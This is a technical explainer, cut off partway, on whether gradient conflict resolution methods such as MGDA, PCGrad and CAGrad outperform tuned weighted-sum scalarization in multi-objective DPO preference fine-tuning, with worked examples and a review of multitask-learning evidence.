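# Do gradient conflict resolution methods outperform tuned scalarization in preference fine-tuning?

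## What is being compared, and what would count as winning?

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on judgements of which of two responses is better. Developers use it after pretraining to make a model more helpful, more truthful or less willing to assist with harm, and they often want several of these at once. The simplest way to pursue several objectives is scalarization, which gives each objective its own loss (a number that training pushes down), multiplies each loss by a fixed weight and minimises the total. Gradient conflict resolution methods, such as PCGrad, MGDA and CAGrad, instead compute a separate gradient for each objective at every training step and change how the gradients combine when they point against each other. Alignment papers from 2025 and 2026 report that such methods beat the weighted sum on language models. Similar reports from multitask learning, where one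 network learns several tasks, often failed to hold up once researchers tuned the weighted sum with equal care, so it is worth checking the newer results in the same way.

### From preference pairs to a loss

Preference fine-tuning uses preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses, of which an annotator prefers one, $y_w$ (for "win"), to the other, $y_l$ (for "lose"). The usual statistical model of these preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that every response has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$. The probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, this probability is 1/2.

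Earlier pipelines fitted a reward model to the pairs and then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's reward without letting it drift far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the second stage has an exact solution on paper. The ideal model gives each response its old probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled. Solving that for $r$ expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels when one subtracts one response's reward from the other's. What remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model, the DPO loss:

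$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\rho_\theta(x,y_w)}{\rho_\theta(x,y_l)}\right)\right],\qquad \rho_\theta(x,y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally from before preference training. The ratio $\rho_\theta(x,y)$ is above one when training has made a response more probable than it was under the reference, and below one when less probable. The dataset of pairs is $\mathcal{D}$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, and $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how closely the model must stay to the reference.

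If training starts from the reference model, both ratios equal one and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.693. The loss on a pair falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. The gradient gives most weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly and little to those it already orders correctly.

### One loss per objective

Which of two responses is better depends on the criterion. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers talked with language models in two separate exercises, choosing the more helpful response in one and the more harmful response in the other, which produced two datasets. In later data collection, annotators compared the same pair of responses on both criteria. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a prompt asking how to become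 a serial killer. Response A refuses and mentions the legal risks, while response B answers the question more completely. B is preferred for helpfulness and A for harmlessness, so the same pair enters the two datasets with opposite labels. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) used the same approach on a larger scale, with 166,800 preference items. It also includes single labels, for which annotators had to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness themselves.

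Applying the DPO formula to the helpfulness pairs gives a loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{help}}$, and applying it to the harmlessness pairs gives $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{harm}}$. Both losses use the same model, reference model and (usually) $\beta$. How often the labels clash depends on the data. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two labels for each of 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries, one from human judgements of quality and one from a rule that prefers the shorter summary. The two labels disagreed in 60% of the pairs.

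### What the weights do

For helpfulness and harmlessness, the weighted sum is

$$\mathcal{L}_w(\theta)=w_{\mathrm{help}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{help}}(\theta)+w_{\mathrm{harm}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{harm}}(\theta),$$

with weights that are not negative and add up to one, so that one can read them as percentages, as Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) put it in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*. Its gradient is the same weighted sum of the two separate gradients. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, call this baseline "DPO loss weighting" and train one model for each setting of the weights. The plain, equally weighted sum goes by the name unitary scalarization, which Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) gave it in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*.

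The serial-killer pair shows what a weight does. Let $p$ be the probability, implied by the model's own rewards, that B beats A. On this pair the helpfulness loss is $-\log p$ and the harmlessness loss is $-\log(1-p)$, so their weighted sum is smallest at $p=w_{\mathrm{help}}$. A helpfulness weight of 0.8 pulls the model towards ranking B first with 80% probability, while equal weights leave it at 50%, where it began. No optimizer can bring both losses on this pair below 0.693, because the helpfulness loss is below that only when $p$ is above a half, and the harmlessness loss only when $p$ is below a half. The choice of weights here is a value judgment, and any room for improving both objectives has to come from the other pairs.

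### Conflict between gradients

Two objectives' gradients conflict when their inner product is negative. *Recon* (2023), a paper on multitask learning, uses a first-order approximation to explain why this matters. A small step of size $\alpha$ against the gradient $g_j$ of one loss changes another loss $\mathcal{L}_i$ by about $-\alpha\, g_i\cdot g_j$, so $\mathcal{L}_i$ increases when the gradients conflict.

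Suppose a toy model has two parameters, and the gradients of its helpfulness and harmlessness losses are $g_{\mathrm{help}}=(2,0)$ and $g_{\mathrm{harm}}=(-1,2)$. Their inner product is −2, so they conflict. A step of size 0.01 on helpfulness alone lowers the helpfulness loss by 0.04 and raises the harmlessness loss by 0.02. A step of the same size on the weighted sum, with weights of 0.5 each, lowers the two losses by 0.01 and 0.015. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, the helpfulness loss falls by 0.028 and the harmlessness loss rises by 0.006. The last case motivates conflict resolution, though some of the methods also change the update in the equally weighted case.

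Conflict between gradients does not by itself mean damage. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), who introduced PCGrad in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, say that averaging the gradients should still reduce the combined loss. They expected trouble only where conflict coincides with very unequal gradient sizes and sharp curvature. For the case without conflict, *MAPES* (2026), a study of aligning one model to several values, points out that when all the gradients have positive cosines with one another, some small step improves every objective.

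### Dominance and the Pareto front

Gradients describe a single training step, so we need different terms to compare finished models. Four hypothetical models are enough to introduce these terms. Lower losses are better.

| Model | Training | Helpfulness loss | Harmlessness loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Equal weights, default settings | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| M2 | Tuned weighted sum, leaning to helpfulness | 0.50 | 0.62 |
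| M3 | Tuned weighted sum, leaning to harmlessness | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| M4 | Gradient conflict resolution method | 0.54 | 0.57 |

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. M3 dominates M1, but M2 does not because its harmlessness loss is higher than M1's. Neither M2 nor M3 dominates the other. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no attainable outcome dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of all such outcomes. An experiment can only estimate the front, using the trained models that no other trained model dominates.

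A global minimum of a weighted sum of losses is always Pareto optimal if every weight is strictly positive, because any point that dominated it would have a smaller sum. If a weight is zero, the minimum may not be Pareto optimal, because the ignored objective might still be improved without worsening the others, as *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) notes. Conversely, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, state that when the losses are convex, some choice of weights reaches each point on the Pareto front, so no algorithm can outperform a well-chosen weighted sum trained to convergence. But neural network losses are not convex in the parameters, and a non-convex front can have points that no choice of weights recovers, according to *Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model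 Learning* (2026).

Training is also not guaranteed to reach a global minimum. The proofs that accompany conflict resolution methods typically establish convergence to a Pareto-critical point, where no small step improves every objective at once. Equivalently, some weighted average of the gradients, with non-negative weights that sum to one, is zero. Every Pareto-optimal point of smooth losses is Pareto-critical, but so is a shallow local minimum dominated by a deeper one elsewhere. Training on an ordinary weighted sum also stops at Pareto-critical points, because when the gradient of the sum is zero, its weights give the required average. Chen and colleagues prove that any limit point of their method is both Pareto-critical and a critical point of the weighted loss. A guarantee of this kind is a sanity check on a method and cannot show that it beats scalarization.

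### A better front, or another point on the same one

M4 dominates M1, so a paper that trained only those two models could truthfully report a gain on both objectives. But M3 also dominates M1, and M3 was trained on a weighted sum. M4 neither dominates M2 or M3 nor is dominated by them. Its trade-off falls between theirs, and a third weighted-sum run with intermediate weights might match it.

Papers often conflate two claims. The stronger one is that a method reaches outcomes that no weighted sum reaches, and so moves the front. A model with losses of 0.49 and 0.54 would be evidence for this, since it dominates both tuned runs. M4 would also be evidence if a fine sweep of the weights, with proper tuning at each setting, failed to match it. The weaker claim is that a method reaches a different or more convenient point on the front that weighted sums already trace. Xin and colleagues accept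 either as useful, provided that a method of the second kind reliably finds good points, with little tuning, as the user's priorities change.

Not having to tune weights is useful. Gupta and colleagues observe that the number of weight combinations grows exponentially with the number of objectives, and Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-DECOUPLED*, argue that good weights are hard to know in advance and that poor ones favour whichever objective is easiest to optimise. However, a weighted sum needs only one backward pass (the computation that yields a gradient) per step, while most conflict resolution methods need a gradient for every objective, an overhead that Kurin and colleagues describe as growing linearly with the number of tasks. One conflict resolution run may still use less compute than a sweep of five or ten weighted-sum runs, but testing this requires comparing the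 total compute of each.

The two DPO papers make different kinds of comparison. Chen and colleagues sweep five weight settings and claim that their method achieves the outermost Pareto front. Vári-Kakas and colleagues compare their method with a single equally weighted baseline, which can support a claim about that baseline but provides little evidence about the front.

### What "tuned" has to cover

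A weighted sum counts as tuned when its loss weights, learning rate, regularization and stopping point have been searched as thoroughly as the conflict resolution method's settings. Each choice of loss weights aims at a different compromise between the objectives. The other three settings also need tuning because a badly trained model can fall short of the Pareto front whatever loss weights are used.

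In DPO the main regularizer is $\beta$, and together with the learning rate it can outweigh the effects under study. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) measured this for single-objective DPO on models of several sizes in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. On a model with 4 billion parameters, the best and worst combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ were about 295 points apart on the Elo rating scale, which means the better model wins about 84.5% of head-to-head comparisons. DPO improved on the starting checkpoint by 176 points, but the worst settings left the model below that checkpoint.

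Good configurations did not transfer reliably between model sizes or datasets, so borrowing settings from other work does not replace tuning. Picking the run with the lowest validation loss also worked poorly. On a scale from 0 (the best configuration in the grid) to 1 (the worst), the runs picked this way averaged 0.62 for chat quality, and for the smallest model the run picked was the worst in the grid. The best learning rate also depended on the measure. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it was five times higher on a group of fixed capability tests than on the chat benchmarks. A comparison therefore has to state which measure the baseline was tuned for and use the same measure for both sides.

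Repeating a run with new random seeds does not replace this search. Xin and colleagues simulated coarse searches over three learning rates in translation models and found that the choice of grid changed the results six to seven times as much as the choice of seed. If a baseline is poorly tuned, narrow error bars across seeds can therefore make a spurious gain look reliable.

There is a precedent in single-objective preference fine-tuning. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned DPO and a set of proposed successors with the same search, over at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. Many of the advertised advantages disappeared, and the tuned successors did about as well as DPO or worse. But losses that compare the two responses with each other still did better than losses that score each response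 separately.

An equally weighted sum at default settings is a weak baseline by this standard. It represents only one of many possible compromises, and equal weights do not ensure equal influence, since the objective with the larger gradient has more influence on the update. The default learning rate and $\beta$ may not suit the model being trained. A method that beats this baseline shows that better results are possible, but a few more runs of the baseline with other settings might have achieved them too.

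The question has two parts that evidence could answer. The first is whether, given the same model, datasets, measures of success and search effort, a gradient conflict resolution method produces models that dominate those from a tuned weighted sum, or that reach trade-offs a fine sweep of the weights cannot. If it does not, the second is whether it reaches a trade-off the developer specified in advance with less total compute, counting every run and every extra gradient.

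## How do gradient conflict resolution methods compute their updates?

Like a weighted sum, every method in this section starts with one gradient $g_i$ for each objective at the current parameters $\theta$. It computes a single vector $d$ from these gradients and updates the parameters to $\theta-\eta d$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. By the first-order approximation from the previous section, this step lowers loss $i$ by about $\eta\, g_i\cdot d$, so $g_i\cdot d$ measures progress on objective $i$.

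This section uses the example $g_1=(3,0)$ and $g_2=(-1,1)$. Their inner product is −3, so they conflict, and $g_1$ is about twice as long as $g_2$. Their equally weighted average is $(1,\,0.5)$, which gives objective 1 progress of 3 and objective 2 progress of −0.5, so an update using it raises loss 2.

### MGDA: the shortest average

Jean-Antoine Désidéri published the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) in 2012, and Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, brought it to deep networks. It considers every weighted average of the gradients and takes the shortest:

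$$d=\sum_i a_i g_i,\qquad a=\arg\min_{a_i\ge 0,\ \sum_i a_i=1}\Big\|\sum_i a_i g_i\Big\|.$$

The algorithm uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients, $d$, because an update based on it improves every objective at a first-order rate of at least $\|d\|^2$. Moving slightly from $d$ towards any gradient $g_i$ gives another weighted average, which cannot be shorter than $d$, and this requires $g_i\cdot d\ge\|d\|^2$. If $d$ is zero, the point is Pareto-critical and the algorithm stops.

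With two gradients the weight on $g_1$ has a closed form,

$$a_1=\frac{\|g_2\|^2-g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_1-g_2\|^2},$$

where one replaces a value below 0 by 0 and a value above 1 by 1. In the example this is $(2+3)/17\approx 0.29$, which leads to $d\approx(0.18,\,0.71)$. Both objectives then make progress of 0.53. They always come out equal when both weights are positive, a property that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, prove and count as a weakness, because an objective with a long way to go can advance no faster than one that is nearly finished.

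MGDA's update depends heavily on the scale of the gradients. Suppose objective 2 is close to its optimum and its gradient shrinks tenfold, to $(-0.1,\,0.1)$. The weight on $g_1$ drops to 0.03, and the length of the update falls from 0.73 to 0.10. Progress on objective 1 falls from 0.53 to about 0.009, although its gradient has not changed. MGDA can also discard a gradient when there is no conflict. If the gradients were $(3,0)$ and $(1,0)$, the shortest weighted average would be $(1,0)$, which gives objective 1's gradient no weight.

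### PCGrad: removing the opposing component

PCGrad (projecting conflicting gradients) acts only on conflict. Yu and colleagues specify the following steps:

1. Make a working copy $\hat g_i$ of each gradient.
2. For each objective $i$, go through the other objectives in random order. Whenever $\hat g_i\cdot g_j$ is negative, subtract from the copy the part that points against $g_j$:
$$\hat g_i\leftarrow \hat g_i-\frac{\hat g_i\cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\,g_j.$$
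3. Combine the copies and hand the result to an ordinary optimizer such as Adam.

In the example, the copy of $g_1$ becomes $(3,0)+1.5\,(-1,1)=(1.5,\,1.5)$, which is perpendicular to $g_2$. The copy of $g_2$ becomes $(-1,1)+\tfrac13(3,0)=(0,1)$, which is perpendicular to $g_1$. Their sum is $(1.5,\,2.5)$, which gives progress of 4.5 on objective 1 and of 1 on objective 2.

When the gradients of two objectives conflict at an angle $\phi$, PCGrad's update makes progress of $\|g_i\|^2\sin^2\phi$ on objective $i$. Both losses therefore fall unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, in which case the projected gradients are zero and PCGrad makes no step. With three or more objectives, PCGrad no longer guarantees that every loss falls, because a later projection can restore a component that an earlier one removed. The result also depends on the random order of the projections.

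### CAGrad: the best worst case near the average

MGDA and PCGrad can both come to rest at many different points of the Pareto front, and the user has no say in which. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, wanted a method that still minimises the average loss. Their CAGrad keeps the update within a set distance of the average gradient $g_0$, and inside that region looks for the vector with the best progress for the worst-off objective:

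$$\max_{d}\ \min_i\ g_i\cdot d\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|d-g_0\|\le c\,\|g_0\|.$$

The constant $c$, from 0 up to but not including 1, sets the radius. Nobody can search directly over a vector with billions of entries at every step, but the problem reduces to one with a single unknown per objective. One finds non-negative weights $q_i$ that sum to one and minimise $g_q\cdot g_0+c\|g_0\|\,\|g_q\|$, where $g_q=\sum_i q_i g_i$, and then sets

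$$d=g_0+c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{g_q}{\|g_q\|}.$$

The update is thus the average gradient plus a correction of fixed length. In the example with $c=0.5$, the average has length 1.12, so the correction has length 0.56. The average harms only objective 2, and the minimisation puts all of $q$ on that objective, so the correction points along $g_2$. The resulting update is about $(0.60,\,0.90)$, which gives progress of 1.81 on objective 1 and 0.29 on objective 2.

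CAGrad does not guarantee that every loss falls. With $c=0$, it is gradient descent on the average loss, and in this example loss 2 rises unless $c$ exceeds about 0.32. When $c$ is about 0.89 or higher, the update points in the same direction as MGDA's. $c$ therefore determines how far the method departs from scalarization, and it needs tuning.

### The same updates as weighted sums

Each of these vectors is a combination of $g_1$ and $g_2$ with positive coefficients. These coefficients are the method's effective weights at that step. MGDA computes them explicitly. CAGrad puts 0.5 on each gradient through the average, and the correction adds another 0.40 to $g_2$. For PCGrad, collecting the terms of the two projections gives

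$$d=\Big(1+\frac{|g_1\cdot g_2|}{\|g_1\|^2}\Big)g_1+\Big(1+\frac{|g_1\cdot g_2|}{\|g_2\|^2}\Big)g_2,$$

which here means 1.33 on $g_1$ and 2.50 on $g_2$. Kurin and colleagues prove the general result: PCGrad amounts to rescaling the losses anew at each step, by factors that are partly random when there are more than two tasks.

If one divides the coefficients by their total, one can compare them with the weights of an ordinary weighted sum.

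| Method | Update | Coefficients on $g_1$, $g_2$ | Normalised weight on $g_1$ | Length | Progress on objectives 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (1.00, 0.50) | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.12 | 3.00, −0.50 |
| PCGrad (sum) | (1.50, 2.50) | 1.33, 2.50 | 0.35 | 2.92 | 4.50, 1.00 |
| MGDA | (0.18, 0.71) | 0.29, 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.53, 0.53 |
| CAGrad, $c=0.5$ | (0.60, 0.90) | 0.50, 0.90 | 0.36 | 1.08 | 1.81, 0.29 |
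| Fixed weights 0.35 and 0.65 | (0.40, 0.65) | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 1.20, 0.25 |

The last row is an ordinary weighted sum, and it also improves both objectives. Weighting $g_1$ by $w$ and $g_2$ by $1-w$ gives the update $(4w-1,\ 1-w)$. Progress is then $3(4w-1)$ on objective 1 and $2-5w$ on objective 2, and both are positive for any $w$ between 0.25 and 0.40. All three conflict resolution methods give $g_1$ a relative weight in this range. Equal weights fall outside it because $g_1$ is longer than $g_2$ and dominates the average.

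For any two conflicting gradients the window is

$$\frac{|g_1\cdot g_2|}{\|g_1\|^2+|g_1\cdot g_2|}\;<\;w\;<\;\frac{\|g_2\|^2}{\|g_2\|^2+|g_1\cdot g_2|},$$

and it closes only when the gradients are exactly opposed, when no update can help both objectives. At a single step, then, these methods do not find a direction that weighted sums lack. Their possible advantage is that they choose new weights at every step. The window moves during training. For the gradients $(2,0)$ and $(-1,2)$ from the previous section it runs from 0.33 to 0.71, so a fixed weight of 0.35 would work at both points, but no theorem says that one weight will fit every step of a run. Nor does a good run have to stay in the window all the time, since a loss that rises at one step can fall at the next.

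Grad conflict is most extreme when the two objectives label the same pair in opposite ways. On the serial-killer pair from the previous section, the helpfulness and harmlessness gradients point in opposite directions whatever the model's current probabilities are. Given that pair alone, MGDA and PCGrad make no update, so the model keeps its initial ranking. A weighted sum moves the model towards the compromise that its weights specify. CAGrad moves it in the same direction if its $g_0$ uses the same weights, but with steps $1-c$ times as long. Avoiding harm to either objective therefore favours the starting model when labels disagree.

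The methods also differ in the length of their updates. In the example, PCGrad's summed update is four times as long as MGDA's. Part of the gap is a matter of convention, since Kurin and colleagues sum PCGrad's projected gradients while Liu and colleagues average them, which halves the length. But MGDA's update is also, by definition, the shortest weighted sum of the gradients whose weights add up to one. If an experiment gives every method the same learning rate, it compares different step lengths as well as different directions, and a gain could come from either. In the example, a weighted sum with weights of 0.35 and 0.65 would take the same step as PCGrad if its learning rate were 3.8 times as high.

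Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, changes both the length and the direction of these updates. It divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients, so constant scaling cancels out and only changes in length from step to step have an effect. Adam's first step keeps little more than the sign of each component. All five updates in the table have two positive components, so Adam's first step would be the same for all of them, and to first order it would leave loss 2 unchanged. The guarantee that every objective makes progress applies to $d$ before Adam transforms it.

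### Versions for language models

Two of the language-model versions try to fix MGDA's sensitivity to short gradients. GAPO, from Li and colleagues, divides each gradient by a power $p$ of its length before looking for the shortest average. With $p=1$ all gradients have unit length, and Vári-Kakas and colleagues use this version with DPO under the name MGDA-Normalised. In the example, the unit gradients are $(1,0)$ and about $(-0.71,\,0.71)$, and the update is about $(0.15,\,0.35)$, which corresponds to a normalised weight of 0.32 on the original $g_1$. Progress is now 0.44 on objective 1 and 0.21 on objective 2, in proportion to the lengths of their gradients.

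With only two objectives, the method averages the two normalised gradients equally, because the shortest weighted average of two unit vectors is their midpoint, whatever the angle between them. Li and colleagues also use $p=2$. For two conflicting gradients, this version's update points in the same direction as PCGrad's but is 17 times shorter in the example.

P-GAPO, the variant of GAPO that accepts user preferences, drops the search for the shortest average altogether. With preferences $w_i$ that sum to one, its update is

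$$d=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|}.$$

This is a weighted sum of normalised gradients. It does not depend on the angle between the gradients, and it can raise one of the losses. In the example, a preference of 0.8 for objective 1 gives the update $(0.66,\,0.14)$, which raises loss 2. Both losses fall only for preferences between about 0.41 and 0.59, and the four settings that Li and colleagues trained (0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8) all lie outside that range. Real gradients may conflict less sharply than those in the example. But if P-GAPO beats a sum with fixed weights, the gain is evidence that equalising gradient lengths helps, and little evidence that resolving conflict does. The same holds for GAPO with $p=1$ and two objectives.

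Vári-Kakas and colleagues object that unit-length gradients treat a finished objective and an unfinished one alike. Their MGDA-Decoupled divides each gradient by its loss instead, finds the coefficients of the shortest average, and then applies those coefficients to the original gradients:

$$a=\arg\min_{a_i\ge0,\ \sum_i a_i=1}\Big\|\sum_i a_i\,\frac{g_i}{\mathcal L_i}\Big\|,\qquad d=\sum_i a_i g_i.$$

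An objective receives a larger coefficient when its gradient is small relative to its remaining loss. The ratio $\mathcal L_i/\|g_i\|$ roughly estimates how far the parameters are from that objective's optimum, assuming the lowest attainable loss is near zero.

A two-parameter example illustrates the idea with two objectives, a gentle bowl and a steep curved valley, that share the same minimum. MGDA-Decoupled came within 0.01 of the minimum in 265 steps, MGDA-Normalised in 319 and equal weights in 1,201. Standard MGDA stalled on the valley floor, where one gradient is almost zero and the shortest weighted average of the two gradients nearly ignores the other. All methods used Adam with the same learning rate. The comparison included no unequal fixed weights, so it is better evidence of how the variants differ than of how well a tuned weighted sum could perform.

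Because of this decoupling, MGDA's guarantee of progress holds for the average of the rescaled gradients but can fail when the coefficients are applied to the original gradients. With losses of 0.6 and 0.5 in the running example, the weight on $g_1$ is 0.34 and both losses fall. With losses of 0.6 and 0.3, the weight is 0.48 and loss 2 rises. Both fall only while $\mathcal L_1/\mathcal L_2$ is between about 0.82 and 1.5. The method therefore does not always find a shared descent direction, although Vári-Kakas and colleagues describe it as doing so. At the start of an ordinary DPO run, every loss equals $\log 2$, so the first step is the same as standard MGDA's.

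CAGrad-Clip, from Chen and colleagues, addresses a different worry, which is that conflict resolution may override what the user asked for. It replaces CAGrad's equal average with the weighted gradient $g_0=\sum_i w_i g_i$, where $w$ holds the user's weights. It then solves for the correction weights $q$ as before, but caps each at the user's weight for that objective:

$$\tilde q_i=\min(q_i,w_i),\qquad \tilde g=\sum_i\tilde q_i g_i,\qquad d=g_0+c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\tilde g}{\|\tilde g\|}.$$

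If $\tilde g$ is zero, the update is $g_0$. In the running example with equal weights and $c=0.5$, the cap has no effect because all of $q$ is on objective 2. Cutting it from 1 to 0.5 shortens $\tilde g$ without changing its direction, and the formula then restores the length.

The cap limits how far the correction can override unequal user weights. Suppose the user puts 0.2 on objective 1 and 0.8 on objective 2. The weighted gradient is $(-0.2,\,0.8)$, which now raises loss 1. Uncapped CAGrad finds $q\approx(0.79,\,0.21)$, so most of the correction serves the objective the user cares about less. The normalised weight on $g_1$ is 0.29, the same as MGDA's, and the user's preference has no influence on the direction at this step. The cap reduces $q$ to $(0.20,\,0.21)$. The update becomes about $(0.16,\,1.00)$, and the normalised weight on $g_1$ falls to 0.28. Both losses still fall, but objective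 2 gains more than without the cap (0.84 against 0.63) and objective 1 gains less (0.48 against 0.63).

With the cap in place, CAGrad can fail to protect even the worst-off objective. Chen and colleagues give an example of a small DPO problem in which two objectives, weighted 0.05 and 0.95, disagree on both preference pairs. Loss 1 starts at 1.41. One step of uncapped CAGrad lowers it to 1.39, while a step on the plain weighted sum raises it to 1.47 and a step of CAGrad-Clip raises it to 1.51. The capped correction points almost the same way as the weighted gradient (cosine 0.98), so it mainly lengthens the step. After 100 steps, the plain weighted sum has the lowest weighted loss, at 0.20, compared with 0.22 for CAGrad-Clip and 0.27 for CAGrad.

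### What a step costs

Once the gradients are available, choosing the weights takes little compute. The methods need only the inner products between gradients, which are three numbers for two objectives and ten for four. The weights have closed-form solutions for two objectives. For more than two, Vári-Kakas and colleagues use the Frank–Wolfe method, a simple iterative solver, capped at 20 iterations. They found the overhead of the inner products negligible with four objectives.

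The overhead of conflict resolution methods comes from computing and storing a separate gradient for each objective. For $K$ objectives, they normally need $K$ backward passes and storage for $K$ gradients, while a weighted sum needs one of each. The amount of extra computation depends on the data. If all objectives label the same examples, the weighted sum can use one pass for all of them, while the other methods must repeat it for each objective. If each objective has its own batch of preference pairs, the weighted sum must also process every batch, so the amount of arithmetic is similar and the overhead is mostly extra memory and moving gradients between processors.

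The overhead varied widely across the benchmarks that Kurin and colleagues timed. PCGrad was roughly 35 times slower than the plain sum on CelebA, an image dataset with 40 labels per image, but took 30% longer on Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset. On a suite of 50 simulated robot tasks, a run with the plain sum took about 15 hours, while PCGrad and MGDA each took more than a week.

Sener and Koltun offer a shortcut for MGDA in networks that have a shared body and a separate output part for each task. The shortcut uses gradients with respect to the body's output, which needs only one backward pass through the body, and minimises an upper bound on MGDA's objective. Kurin and colleagues used the same kind of gradient for MGDA on CelebA, where the methods that relied on it took between 1.05 and 2.4 times as long as the plain sum. A language model that learns helpfulness and harmlessness normally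 uses all its parameters for both, so it lacks the separate output parts that the shortcut requires.

Memory is the tighter limit for language models. At two bytes per parameter, one gradient for a model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 gigabytes, so four objectives need 56. Li and colleagues avoid this by computing their weights from the last layer's gradients alone. The weights then reflect conflict in that layer, which may differ from conflict in other layers. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Hoang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that conflicts were concentrated in particular layers, often early or late ones.

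Large training runs also make these methods harder to apply, because they split the model and its gradients across many processors. The processors normally combine gradients in pieces, called buckets, while the backward pass is still running, and free memory as they go. A method that compares whole gradients has to wait until they are complete. Hoang and colleagues instead apply MGDA, PCGrad or CAGrad separately to each bucket as it arrives, so the extra memory is at most one bucket, however many objectives there are.

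Applying MGDA to each bucket separately changes the algorithm as well as its resource use. If each of the two parameters in the running example is its own bucket, the gradients are 3 and −1 in the first bucket and 0 and 1 in the second. The shortest weighted average is zero in both, so bucket-level MGDA stops at a point where ordinary MGDA would improve both objectives. Real buckets hold far more parameters, which makes stopping this way much less likely. But each bucket still has its own effective weights, so the full update may not match the gradient of any single weighted sum of the losses.

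## What did fair comparisons in multitask learning find?

The papers that brought MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad to multitask learning reported large gains. In 2022 two research groups repeated such comparisons with better-tuned weighted sums, and most of the gains disappeared. Later work found, however, that some newer optimizers clearly beat equal weights on harder problems, though well-chosen unequal weights nearly match them.

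### The gains first reported

In *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, Sener and Koltun tested MGDA on three image problems. On CelebA, a set of about 200,000 face photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each, the average error was 9.62% with equal weights and 8.25% with MGDA. On a three-task version of Cityscapes, MGDA raised the segmentation score, which measures how well predicted and true regions overlap, from 54.6% to 66.6%. On Multi-MNIST, where a network reads two overlapping handwritten digits, they searched over fixed weights and reported that no weighting came close to MGDA. They did not run this search on CelebA because a grid over 40 weights is infeasible.

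Yu and colleagues reported their most striking result for PCGrad on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. A single policy trained with PCGrad learned all 10 tasks in the MT10 benchmark and about 70% of the 50 tasks in MT50, while ordinary joint training failed to learn half of the tasks in either. On CelebA, they compared PCGrad only with MGDA, not with a weighted sum. PCGrad had an error of 8.69% and MGDA had 8.95%. They got the MGDA figure by rerunning Sener and Koltun's code, but Sener and Koltun had published an error of 8.25%. The two MGDA results therefore differed by 0.70 points, more than twice PCGrad's 0.26-point advantage.

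Liu and colleagues measured how far a multitask model falls short, on average across tasks, of separate networks trained on one task each. On NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes with three tasks, the shortfall was 5.59% with equal weights and 0.20% with CAGrad. On a two-task version of Cityscapes (labelling the objects in a street scene and estimating their distance), it was 22.6% with equal weights and 11.6% with CAGrad. On MT10, the success rate was 49% for ordinary joint training and 83% for CAGrad. In the image experiments, they tried nine values of CAGrad's constant $c$ but kept the loss weights equal for every method, so they did not tune the weighted sum as they tuned CAGrad.

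### Equal weights in a shared pipeline

Kurin and colleagues ran equal weights, MGDA, PCGrad, IMTL, GradDrop and random loss weighting through the same experimental pipeline. IMTL computes an update that makes the same angle with every task's gradient. GradDrop randomly masks gradient entries where the tasks' signs disagree. Random loss weighting draws new weights at every step without using the gradients, so it is a useful control.

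The researchers allowed every method to use regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. On CelebA, they chose the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, separately for each method from three values. They also added dropout, which switches off random units during training, to the shared network. They selected models on validation data and reported results on separate test data. Several earlier papers had reported the validation results themselves, which can make a model chosen partly by luck look better than it is.

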